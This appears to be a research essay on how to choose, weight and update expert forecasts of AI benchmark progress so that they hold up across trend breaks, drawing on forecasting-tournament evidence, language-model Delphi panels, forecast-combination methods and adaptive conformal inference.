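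A single straight line predicted the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and the mathematics index less accurately than curves that allowed for faster growth. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The main conclusions held across four ways of choosing the data, including one that filled in the days between record-setting releases so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

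The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, making it easier to train models. An organiser who chose experts by their forecasts in those subjects might favour people who expect fast growth everywhere, including in areas where it hasn't happened.

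The objection is also weaker for quantile forecasts. If a FrontierMath score is above an expert's 95% quantile in percentage points, it is still above that quantile after the organiser converts both numbers to log-odds. Any conversion that keeps scores in the same order leaves the Classical Model's accuracy score unchanged. The choice of scale can change how large a miss looks and whether a graph seems to bend, but not whether the outcome falls within the expert's range.

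It is still unclear whether 2024 brought a single break in the trend or the start of a continuing acceleration. Epoch AI acknowledges that its earlier method for detecting accelerations assumed one breakpoint, while real ones might be more gradual. It dates the change to April 2024 on the Capabilities Index and to October 2024 for METR's time horizon. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two separate lines.

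The two explanations lead to forecasts for September 2028 that differ by about 25 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the frontier keeps gaining 14 points a year from GPT-6 Astra's 166, it reaches 194. If METR's 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic applied to the whole frontier from now on, the frontier would reach about 219.

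## Whether accuracy carries over to longer and broader forecasts

If an expert forecast last year's benchmark scores well, an organiser may want to rely on her to forecast a benchmark she hasn't seen before, the same benchmark in five years, or a broader outcome, such as when AI systems will do most paid work or how much harm criminals will do with them. Research on forecasters gives good reason to rely on her for new questions over a similar period, but there is very little evidence about longer or broader forecasts.

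### New questions over a similar period

The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from geopolitics. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes a contest, held from 2011 to 2015, in which a US intelligence research agency funded five university groups to predict hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts from volunteers, won with the best Brier score. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that the project had over 9,000 participants and 600 questions. After the first year, the project placed the most accurate 2% of participants in teams of their own and called them superforecasters.

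AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next. Someone one standard deviation better than average in one year would typically be about 0.65 standard deviations better than average in the next. If the differences in accuracy between forecasters had been pure luck, the correlation would have been close to zero.

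AI Impacts also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. If scores followed a normal distribution with a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would reach the top 2% again. Either the project had a looser standard for keeping the title, or being on an elite team helped people stay accurate. Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of these teams were more likely to share news and question one another. Experts surveyed separately wouldn't have that help, so the 0.65 correlation is a better guide than the 70% to how well their accuracy will last.

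Even that figure may be somewhat too high for her purposes. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) explains that forecasters chose which questions to answer. Someone who picked easy ones every year would therefore look consistently skilled unless the scores accounted for difficulty.

*Human judgement forecasting tournaments* reports two contests about COVID-19 among public health practitioners in England, with 17 participants in the first and 9 of them in the second. Their results in the two contests had minimal correlation. This is weak evidence against the larger project, because with nine people, a true correlation of 0.65 could easily produce an observed value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

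Some of the skill also seems to carry over to other kinds of judgment. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters laboratory tasks that tested whether they judged similar cases similarly, judged different cases differently, and obeyed the rules of probability. The superforecasters did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and students with no forecasting experience.

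It is therefore reasonable to expect an expert who did well on ten benchmarks to do better than average on an eleventh over a similar period. The out-of-sample tests of performance weights also support this. The geopolitical evidence may still overstate how well AI forecasters' accuracy carries over, because benchmark scores are more closely related to one another than bond yields and civil wars are.

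### Longer periods

According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), Good Judgment Project forecasters stayed accurate for years, but their questions covered a few weeks to several months. The project's results show that people who are good at short-range forecasts stay good at them, but not that the same people are good at long-range ones.

Short-range and long-range forecasts may call for different knowledge. A benchmark score three months from now depends heavily on which models developers are about to release, while a score five years from now depends much more on the rate of progress. Suppose one expert expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by 10 points a year and another expects 14. Their forecasts differ by 20 points after five years but by only one point after three months, which is too little to measure reliably. A short-range question therefore barely tests beliefs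 about the rate of progress, which matter most for the long-range forecast.

Other habits, such as setting wide enough ranges, probably help over any time span. If an expert's 90% ranges contain only half the outcomes in three-month forecasts, it would be odd to trust her ranges in five-year forecasts. Short-term questions may therefore be more useful for identifying experts to distrust than for choosing among the rest, though nobody seems to have tested this on AI forecasts.

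RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warns that good calibration on short, precise questions may not extend to long, vague ones. The warning is sensible, but the review cites no data for it, and language models drafted most of the text before researchers checked and revised it. Accuracy could still carry over fairly well without being guaranteed to, and an organiser who is setting weights needs to know how strong the relationship is.

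The review's comparison also changes how far ahead the forecast looks and how precise the question is at the same time. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) makes the related objection that the clear-cut questions in forecasting tournaments don't represent the messiness of real situations. An organiser can make a question less vague by rewriting it, but can't shorten the wait for its answer.

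Vague wording can change forecasts by decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey in which researchers gave a median of 45 years until machines had an even chance of reaching high-level machine intelligence. The median was 120 years for a question about outperforming humans at all jobs, which was worded to be logically equivalent. In a later version of the survey, the corresponding dates were 2047 and 2116. RAND explains the later gap by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. It is too early to compare forecasters' accuracy on such questions if readers can't agree on whether the questions mean the same thing.

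Existing AI forecasts are little help in choosing long-range forecasters. Short-run accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-run risks, and AI Digest respondents with short and long timelines predicted benchmark results about equally well. Even if accuracy carried over perfectly, giving the accurate forecasters more weight would hardly have changed the average long-run estimate, because their long-run views didn't differ systematically from those of the other forecasters.

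### The 2018 survey of AI researchers

Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to use short-range questions to learn about forecasts reaching decades ahead. Their crude test separated the 41 experts who had answered 0% or 100% to any calibration question from the other 116. They then compared the two groups' forecasts for five scenarios, such as AI systems able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. They compared both the median date and the spread, meaning the number of years between an expert's 10% and 90% forecasts, and adjusted for job, region, gender and the conference each expert had attended.

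The groups' medians didn't differ significantly in any scenario, but their spreads did in the two 99% scenarios (p = 0.031 and 0.011). If the researchers used natural logarithms, the estimates imply that one group's ranges were about 1.7 and 1.8 times as wide as the other's in those scenarios.

The paper doesn't state which group the variable marks. If it marks the experts who avoided certainty, they also gave wider long-range forecasts, as one would expect. If it marks those who claimed certainty, the people who were sure about the next three years were less sure than the others about the next fifty. The paper's figures for how well the regressions fit also look unreliable. Without the new variable, the figures for the two 99% scenarios are identical, which suggests a copying error.

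A clearer result would still have been weak evidence, because the method sorts experts by confidence and ignores whether they were right. One question was whether fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021. None were, so an expert who said 0% would have a perfect Brier score of 0 but be placed in the suspect group, while one who said 90% would score 0.81 and would not be in the suspect group. The comparison also couldn't show whether either group's long-range forecasts were accurate, since those dates were decades away. The deadlines for the calibration questions have now passed, so someone with the original answers could score them for accuracy, although four questions are far too few to rank anyone.

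### Language models as the experts

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used the same reasoning to test language models as substitutes for human experts. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates independently, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and write the summary. They wanted to estimate cybersecurity risks that nobody can observe directly, such as how much AI assistance raises an attacker's chance of success, so they first tested the method on benchmark results, where the answers are known.

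On Cybench, the benchmark of hacking tasks, the panel estimated one AI agent's success rate from descriptions of all 16 agents and the success rates of the other 15. Lorenz and Fritz ran similar tests on two other cybersecurity benchmarks, BountyBench and CyberGym. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlations between estimates and actual results were between 0.87 and 0.95. Estimates that were always 20 points too low could still correlate strongly with the results, but the average error on Cybench was under 5 points for both models.

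These results are impressive for filling a gap in a table, but forecasting is much harder. In one case, the model predicted a score of around 30% for an agent because the agent seemed weaker than two that had scored 38% and 60% and stronger than one that had scored 22.5%. Someone forecasting the next frontier score has no higher result to use as an upper limit. The comparison method was also very easy to beat on Cybench and CyberGym. It predicted each agent's score from the average of the others, which always gives a correlation of −1 with the actual scores, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest. Ranking the agents by their results on other benchmarks would have been a harder test.

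#### Whether the models had seen the results

BountyBench and CyberGym came out in May and June 2025, after both models' stated knowledge cutoffs (September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for Opus 4.1). Cybench came out in August 2024, so some of its results could have been in the models' training data.

The Cybench estimates were good when Lorenz and Fritz showed the agents' names and poor when they hid them. The two first cited this as evidence against recall, but recall would produce the same pattern, since a model can't retrieve a remembered score without knowing which agent it belongs to.

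An expanded version of the paper has much better tests of whether the models simply remembered the scores. When the researchers asked the models for the Cybench scores without showing them any other results, the average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test. When they kept only agents whose results appeared after the cutoffs, the errors rose slightly from the main test, to 5.3 and 6.7. Memory of the scores therefore can't explain most of the accuracy.

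The agent descriptions may have leaked information about the BountyBench results. Lorenz and Fritz generated them automatically from developers' documentation and publications about the agents. One describes an agent's offensive and defensive behaviour as balanced, and that agent succeeded at 55% of the exploitation tasks and 50% of the patching tasks. This description would be a hint if the publications included BountyBench's own results. A leak wouldn't change the conclusion much, because the correlation was already about 0.82 when the models were given only anonymous numbers.

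#### From benchmark results to unobservable risk

Lorenz and Fritz would reject a panel whose benchmark estimates are poor, but they consider good estimates only "partial validation". They also check that the panel's estimates respond to evidence and resemble those of human experts. This reasoning is fair, but their own results show that passing the benchmark test can do little to narrow down the answer.

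GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 did almost equally well on the benchmarks. The researchers then gave both models questions from a study by Barrett and colleagues of how AI assistance would affect ransomware attacks. These were the median answers for the most capable AI system in the study:

| | Without AI assistance | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
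| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the medians gives roughly 8,400 attempts for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus 4.1, a 19-fold difference. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong, although both models passed the benchmark test. GPT-5.1's estimate is closer to that of the human experts, but nobody knows whether the experts are right.

The two models' forecasts also diverged over longer periods. In a repeat of a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, both models gave a median of about 65 mm for 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. Their medians for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6, which a comparison of only their 2050 forecasts would have missed.

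### Agreeing on scores and disagreeing on what they mean

People, like language models, disagree about what benchmark results mean. Lorenz and Fritz report a study by Murray and colleagues in which two panels of human experts estimated an attacker's chance of success with help from an AI system that could solve a particular Cybench task. The panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Both panels were given the same information about what the system could do, so they weren't disagreeing about benchmark scores.

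Suppose an optimist and a sceptic both give an 80% chance that an AI system will score 90% on a benchmark of office tasks by 2028. The optimist thinks such a system would have a 50% chance of automating half of all office work within two years, while the sceptic thinks the chance is 5%. If both think that automating this much work would require such a system, their forecasts for it are 40% and 4%.

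When a system reaches 90%, both experts get the same score, because they gave that result the same probability. If they also agree on a hundred more benchmark questions, their weights will stay equal. The organiser could learn something indirectly if people who forecast benchmarks well also tended to judge their consequences well, but to establish that, she would need to know how some of those consequences turned out.

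RAND's review describes some researchers who believe that current methods will lead to AGI and others who think AGI will require new ones. Both groups expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the gains will extend to tasks unlike those in the tests.

Evidence from outside the benchmarks can distinguish between such views. The review cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced software developers were 19% slower when they used AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Two experts who agreed on every coding benchmark that spring could have made opposite forecasts of the trial's result, and no coding score could have shown which of them was right. Developers now have much better tools, so the trial is weak evidence of how AI affects their work today.

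A better benchmark might narrow the disagreement without settling it. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test reasoning on problems that a system couldn't solve from memory. Scores on it and its successor rose quickly, but according to RAND's review, it is unclear whether the systems had become better at abstract reasoning or at that kind of puzzle.

Even a perfect measure of AI ability would leave much of the ransomware question unanswered. The answers from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both included limits such as law enforcement and the number of victims worth attacking, but differed on how much those limits would restrict attacks. An expert on criminal groups might judge that better than someone who had forecast every Cybench score correctly.

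## Designing a set that can survive a change of trend

Past results cannot show when the next trend break will come, but an organiser can avoid a question set that rewards experts for ruling breaks out. She can do this when choosing and wording the questions, setting the weights and updating the forecast. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from economics, finance and simulations, so applying them to AI forecasts requires some extrapolation.

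### Sampling from several periods

The organiser first fixes a rule that picks questions without regard to how they turned out. For example, she could set as-of dates of 1 January and 1 July in every year since 2021. For each date, she would take every benchmark whose frontier score was then between 1% and 90% and ask for the frontier score six months later. If this gives too many questions, she draws the same number at random from each half-year.

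Drawing questions from several half-years keeps a single stretch of progress from determining every answer. Suppose an expert's errors have a correlation of 0.5 on questions from the same half-year and are unrelated otherwise. By Calleo's formula for the effective number of questions, twelve questions from one half-year count as 3.6 independent ones, while three questions from each of four half-years count as 8.4.

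The gain is smaller if experts' errors have some other common source. Calleo checked for this in three studies by testing whether experts tended to err in the same direction on questions about the same region, period or type of quantity. Period mattered in both studies of political violence. In the study of oil and growth, period made no detectable difference, but region did. For AI benchmarks, experts' errors could similarly be related when the same organisation runs the tests, so the organiser should spread the questions over testers as well as dates.

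The main drawback of including older periods is that experts know how they turned out. Forecasts recorded at the time avoid this problem, and some forecasters have taken part in several of the contests since 2021. But a set that included contest results from both 2022 and 2025 would have shown that the imaginary expert who always expected twice the median gain did well in the first year and poorly in the second.

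#### Whether choosing breaks is itself hindsight

An organiser who deliberately includes known breaks in trend can identify them only in hindsight, and she will tend to pick the famous ones. Experts who see many breaks in the questions may conclude that breaks are common. Someone who always forecasts a jump would also score far too well on such a set.

A fixed rule for choosing questions gives some protection. The rule above would include the jump on MATH in the first half of 2022. It would miss o3's jump on FrontierMath, because the benchmark appeared after 1 July 2024 and o3 had already raised the record by 1 January 2025. If the organiser adds that question by hand, she should also add questions the rule missed from periods when scores changed little.

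If the rule yields too few breaks to test anyone, the organiser can include extra ones and correct for it in the scoring. Suppose 20% of all the half-years she could have used contained a break, but half of her questions come from such periods. Two experts have these average losses, where lower is better:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from steady periods | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Questions from periods with a break | 0.40 | 0.15 |
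| Plain average | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| Average with breaks counted at 20% | 0.120 | 0.126 |

B looks much better on the plain average but slightly worse after the correction. A is the better choice if breaks occur in fewer than about 22% of periods, and B if they occur in more.

The record is too short to tell which it is, because two breaks in ten half-years would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The rate also depends on how a break is defined. If the organiser counts a break whenever a score falls outside the baseline forecast's 90% range, about one period in ten will qualify by chance even if the trend never changes. She should therefore publish the two averages separately, along with the break rate at which the ranking changes, so that readers can apply their own estimate of the break rate.

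### Asking about a break separately

An expert who gives a single set of quantiles may picture the trend continuing and put a modest range around it. To make her consider the alternative, the organiser can split the question:

1. Define a break by something other than the score in question, for example the Epoch Capabilities Index gaining at least 25 points a year over the next two years.
2. Ask for the chance of a break.
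3. Ask for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the benchmark score if there is no break, and again if there is one.
4. Average the two distributions, weighting each by the chance of that case.

Suppose an expert gives a 15% chance of a break in the trend. Her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the score are 40%, 55% and 70% without a break, and 60%, 85% and 95% with one. If she spreads her probability evenly within each bin, the chance of a score above 80% is 3.3% without a break and 59% with one. The combined chance is 0.85 × 3.3% + 0.15 × 59%, or about 12%. The organiser then finds the combined 95% quantile, the score with a 5% chance of being exceeded, which is 91%.

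| Chance of a break | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| 5% | 40% | 56% | 84% |
| 15% | 40% | 58% | 91% |
| 30% | 40% | 61% | 93% |

A 15% chance of a break moves the 95% quantile by 21 points and the median by three. A 5% chance is enough to produce most of that change, so experts who disagree about whether the chance of a break is 5% or 30% can still agree that scores in the eighties are possible. The organiser has to average the distributions, because averaging the two 95% quantiles with the same weights would give only 74%.

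The definition in the first step matters because defining a break by the benchmark's own score would decide part of the forecast in advance. If a break meant any score above 75%, for example, the expert couldn't describe a break in which this benchmark stayed at 75% or lower. A general measure also lets the organiser ask for the chance of a break once and use that estimate for every benchmark in the set, which keeps the answers consistent. She can add a slowdown as a third case in the same way.

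Splitting the question requires seven numbers from the expert instead of three, and some of them are awkward to give. When progress is fast, many experts will want to give 100% as their 95% quantile. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that the outer quantiles can't equal the limits of the scale, and suggest that experts think about relative frequencies. Small benchmarks make this harder. If a benchmark has 43 problems and an expert's median is 42 solved, the only higher score is the maximum.

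Hanea and Nane also argue that calibration questions should have exactly the same format as the target question. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. If the target question is split into separate cases, the organiser should therefore split at least some of the calibration questions in the same way.

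Only one case in a split question ever gets a result. If the trend doesn't break, nobody learns whether the expert's forecast for a break was any good, and a colleague who gave a break only a 2% chance gets a better Brier score than the expert. Splitting the question therefore improves the organiser's published forecast more than it improves the test of the expert. The 2025 biorisk survey asked experts conditional questions of this kind, such as the risk of an epidemic if AI gained certain capabilities. It is unclear whether the format makes benchmark forecasts more accurate, but an organiser could find out by giving it to a random half of her panel.

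### Mixing performance weights with equal weights

The organiser can limit how much any set of questions affects the pooled forecast by moving each expert's weight towards an equal share:

w = λw_perf + (1 − λ)/E

Here w_perf is the expert's performance weight, E is the number of experts and λ is a number from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, the trend held on all ten benchmarks. Expert A had given a 2% chance of a break and Expert B had given 20%. Treating the ten results as independent gave Expert A a performance weight of 0.88 and Expert B a weight of 0.12.

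| λ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Pooled chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 4% |

*A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) credits Clemen and Winkler with proposing a version of this idea in 1986. Readers comparing papers should check how each one defines λ, since in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) a value of 1 means equal weights.

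Mixing helps because the organiser estimates performance weights from a short record, and errors in those estimates add error to the forecast. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the added variance for two forecasts as var(ŵ) × var(y₁ − y₂), where ŵ is the estimated weight and y₁ and y₂ are the forecasts. If the weight has a standard error of 0.2 and the difference between the forecasts has a standard deviation of 20 points, the added variance is 0.04 × 400 = 16, equivalent to an extra error of 4 points. Setting λ to 0.5 halves this error but adds some bias if the experts deserve unequal weights.

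Economists have found equal weights hard to beat in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) attributes this to the forecasters' errors, which were about equally large and had correlations of around 0.995. Experts who forecast AI performance disagree far more, so weighting them by past accuracy has more room to improve the combined forecast.

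AI forecasters have short records that span a change in the trend. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) treats equal performance as a plausible default when the history is short or relative performance is unstable, and both conditions apply here. Performance weights can score well on the calibration questions and still do worse than equal weights on other questions. In San Diego, one of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, performance weights scored 0.61 on the questions used to set them, compared with 0.36 for equal weights. But performance weights did worse than equal weights on held-out questions, no matter how many questions the researchers used to set the weights.

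The drawback of mixing is that a poor forecaster keeps some influence. With two experts and λ = 0.5, nobody's weight can fall below 25%. With twenty experts the minimum is 2.5% each, but twelve poor forecasters would still hold at least 30% between them. The organiser can first remove forecasters whose ranges miss repeatedly (ten questions can be enough to identify them) and then mix the weights of the rest. She should also choose λ before she sees the scores. If only three or four separate periods are available, a value tuned on past results will mostly reflect chance events in those periods.

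Some methods also use the current forecasts to set weights. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) introduces one that reduces an expert's weight if her forecast is far from the consensus. This can remove careless answers, but it is risky around a trend break. In Steinhardt's first contest, it would have reduced the weight of a forecaster who expected 40% on MATH because that was far above the group's forecast, even though the actual score was higher still.

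### Leaving out a benchmark or a period

Cooke and Goossens recommend removing one question at a time and recalculating the pooled forecast. The organiser should also do this with each benchmark and each whole period, and note how far the forecast moves, because removing one question at a time isn't enough if the others from the same period all point the same way.

In the earlier scoring example, Expert A had five outcomes on each side of her medians, and five of Expert B's outcomes were above her 95% quantiles. Suppose B's five misses all came from one period when scores jumped, and the other five questions came from a steady period. Suppose also that A's outcomes split as evenly as possible around her medians in both periods, and that the two experts are equally informative. On the target question, A gave a 72.5% chance of a score above 70%, and B gave 5%.

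| Questions used | A's accuracy score | B's accuracy score | Pooled chance of a score above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.55 | 0.0006 | 72.4% |
| Steady period only | 0.74 | 0.74 | 38.8% |
| Jump period only | 0.74 | 0.000001 | 72.5% |

One period accounts for the whole difference between the experts, and removing it moves the forecast by 34 points. With mixed weights and λ = 0.5, the forecast would start at 56%, and removing the period would move it by 17 points.

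A large movement isn't enough reason to drop the period, which may contain the only evidence of how experts handle a jump. But a reader who thinks the jump was a one-off would want the lower forecast, so the organiser should publish the forecasts with and without that period.

This check measures how sensitive the forecast is and doesn't show which weights are more accurate. To test accuracy, the organiser can set the weights using all periods but one and score the pooled forecast on the period she left out. That is a harder test than Colson and Cooke's, in which questions with a shared cause could fall in both the training set and the test set. Their objection to leaving out one question at a time still applies in part, since removing a period also removes evidence in favour of whoever did well in it. With four periods she also gets only four results, which is enough to detect a serious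 failure but not to fine-tune anything.

The organiser can also remove experts one at a time, an option that Hanea and Nane describe in the Classical Model's standard software. They point out that even an expert with zero weight can affect the result by changing the range of values used to calculate the information scores. If the organiser fixes that range at 0% to 100%, a large change in the pooled forecast when one expert is removed shows that the forecast depends on that person.

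### Adding new results and discounting old ones

The organiser can keep updating the weights in a forecast for 2030 after 2026. She can add short-range questions every few months, score them as they resolve and recalculate the weights. If a source corrects a result, as happened with OSWorld in the AI Digest survey, she recalculates again and says so.

She can also give older results less weight. Suppose she asks ten questions a year and halves each result's weight every year. After four years she has 40 results, but the usual formula for unequal weights (the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares) gives an effective sample size of about 26, even if the questions are independent.

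Discounting lets the weights follow a change in who forecasts well. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes numerical examples in which changing weights helped substantially when the individual forecasts changed structurally. *Expert Aggregation for Financial Forecasting* (2021) combined thirteen forecasting models for share trading. The weights were fairly stable from 1992 to 2000, shifted quickly when the market changed in 2001, and were stable again until 2016. The paper attributes part of the method's success to this shift. Those models were continually tested against new market data, whereas an AI panel may get a few dozen results a year.

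Discounting old results also works against sampling from several periods. If weights halve every year, results from the break in April 2024 would have about 18% of their original weight by October 2026. After a few more steady years, almost all the weight would again be on results that followed the trend. The organiser can avoid this by discounting old results to judge who understands the current pace of progress, but counting them in full to judge whether an expert's ranges are wide enough.

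None of this directly scores the five-year forecast, which resolves only once. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* describes a method for such cases that adjusts weights when the stream of forecasts suddenly changes. The organiser could at least ask the experts what they have learned when this happens.

### Widening ranges after misses

The organiser can also correct the ranges using conformal inference, which sets them from past errors. If 90% of a method's past errors were smaller than 13 points, the next forecast gets a range of 13 points on either side. This works if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A trend break violates that condition because the errors after it are larger than the ones before.

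Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the ranges after every result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the ranges, such as 0.10 for 90% ranges. The working value αₜ sets the width of the current range, and a smaller αₜ makes it wider. The term errₜ is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how much each result changes the next range.

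This example uses the statistical baseline, which has a typical error of 8.2 points, and assumes normal errors, with α set to 0.10 and γ to 0.05. The first result is close to the forecast. Then the trend changes, and the next two scores are each 22 points above their forecasts.

| Step | αₜ | Range around the forecast | Outcome | Calculation | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±13.5 points | Inside | 0.100 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 0) | 0.105 |
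| 2 | 0.105 | ±13.3 points | Outside | 0.105 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | ±15.4 points | Outside | 0.060 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) | 0.015 |

The range was at its narrowest when the trend broke, because the previous result had fallen inside it and narrowed it slightly. After three steps it was ±19.9 points, still too narrow to cover another error of 22 points. A third miss would push αₜ below zero, and the range would then cover every possible score. The formula uses only past misses, so it can't widen the range before the first one.

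Adaptive ranges work well with enough data. Gibbs and Candès applied them to the daily volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, ranges that didn't adapt failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90% coverage. But that coverage is an average over about two years of trading, so it could hide a cluster of misses at the start of the crisis.

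The mathematical guarantee also applies only to an average. For any data, the share of misses over T results differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ), where α₁ is the starting value. With the numbers above, this limit is 19/T. Guaranteeing a difference of at most five percentage points takes 380 results, or almost 32 years of monthly results. With twenty results, the limit is 95 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the one ordinary conformal inference gives when its assumptions hold.

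A larger γ adapts faster but makes the ranges fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, so αₜ would need 23 misses in a row to fall from 0.10 to below zero. That suits daily prices but is far too slow for benchmarks. They also tried replacing errₜ with a weighted average of all past misses, with each miss's weight falling by 5% per step, and found almost identical results with smoother changes.

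If ten benchmarks resolve in the same month, the organiser shouldn't apply the formula ten times, because one advance may have caused all the misses. She can treat the month as one step and use the share of misses as errₜ. Six misses out of ten would then lower αₜ by 0.025. This keeps short-range forecasts calibrated after a break, but the five-year forecast has to allow for a break before it happens, and that allowance has to come from the experts' own estimates.

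### What a published forecast should disclose

Costa suggests asking of any dated AI forecast whether it links different benchmark versions properly, records how each test was run, and allows for results that share a source. For a forecast that relies on calibration questions, the organiser should publish:

- The rule for choosing questions, the date she fixed it, and any questions she added, changed or annulled afterwards.
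- The benchmark version, test harness, source and as-of date for each question, and the share of answers that come from each source.
- How many questions come from periods with a trend break, how she defined a break, and the experts' scores in those periods and in steady ones.
- How she kept the answers from the experts, and which questions each expert skipped.
- The experts' skill against a continued trend, and the effective number of questions with the correlation she assumed.
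- Every expert's forecast and weight, the value of λ, and the pooled forecast with equal weights.
- The chance of a break that each expert gave, and the forecast for each case.
- The benchmark, period and expert whose removal moves the pooled forecast furthest, and by how much.
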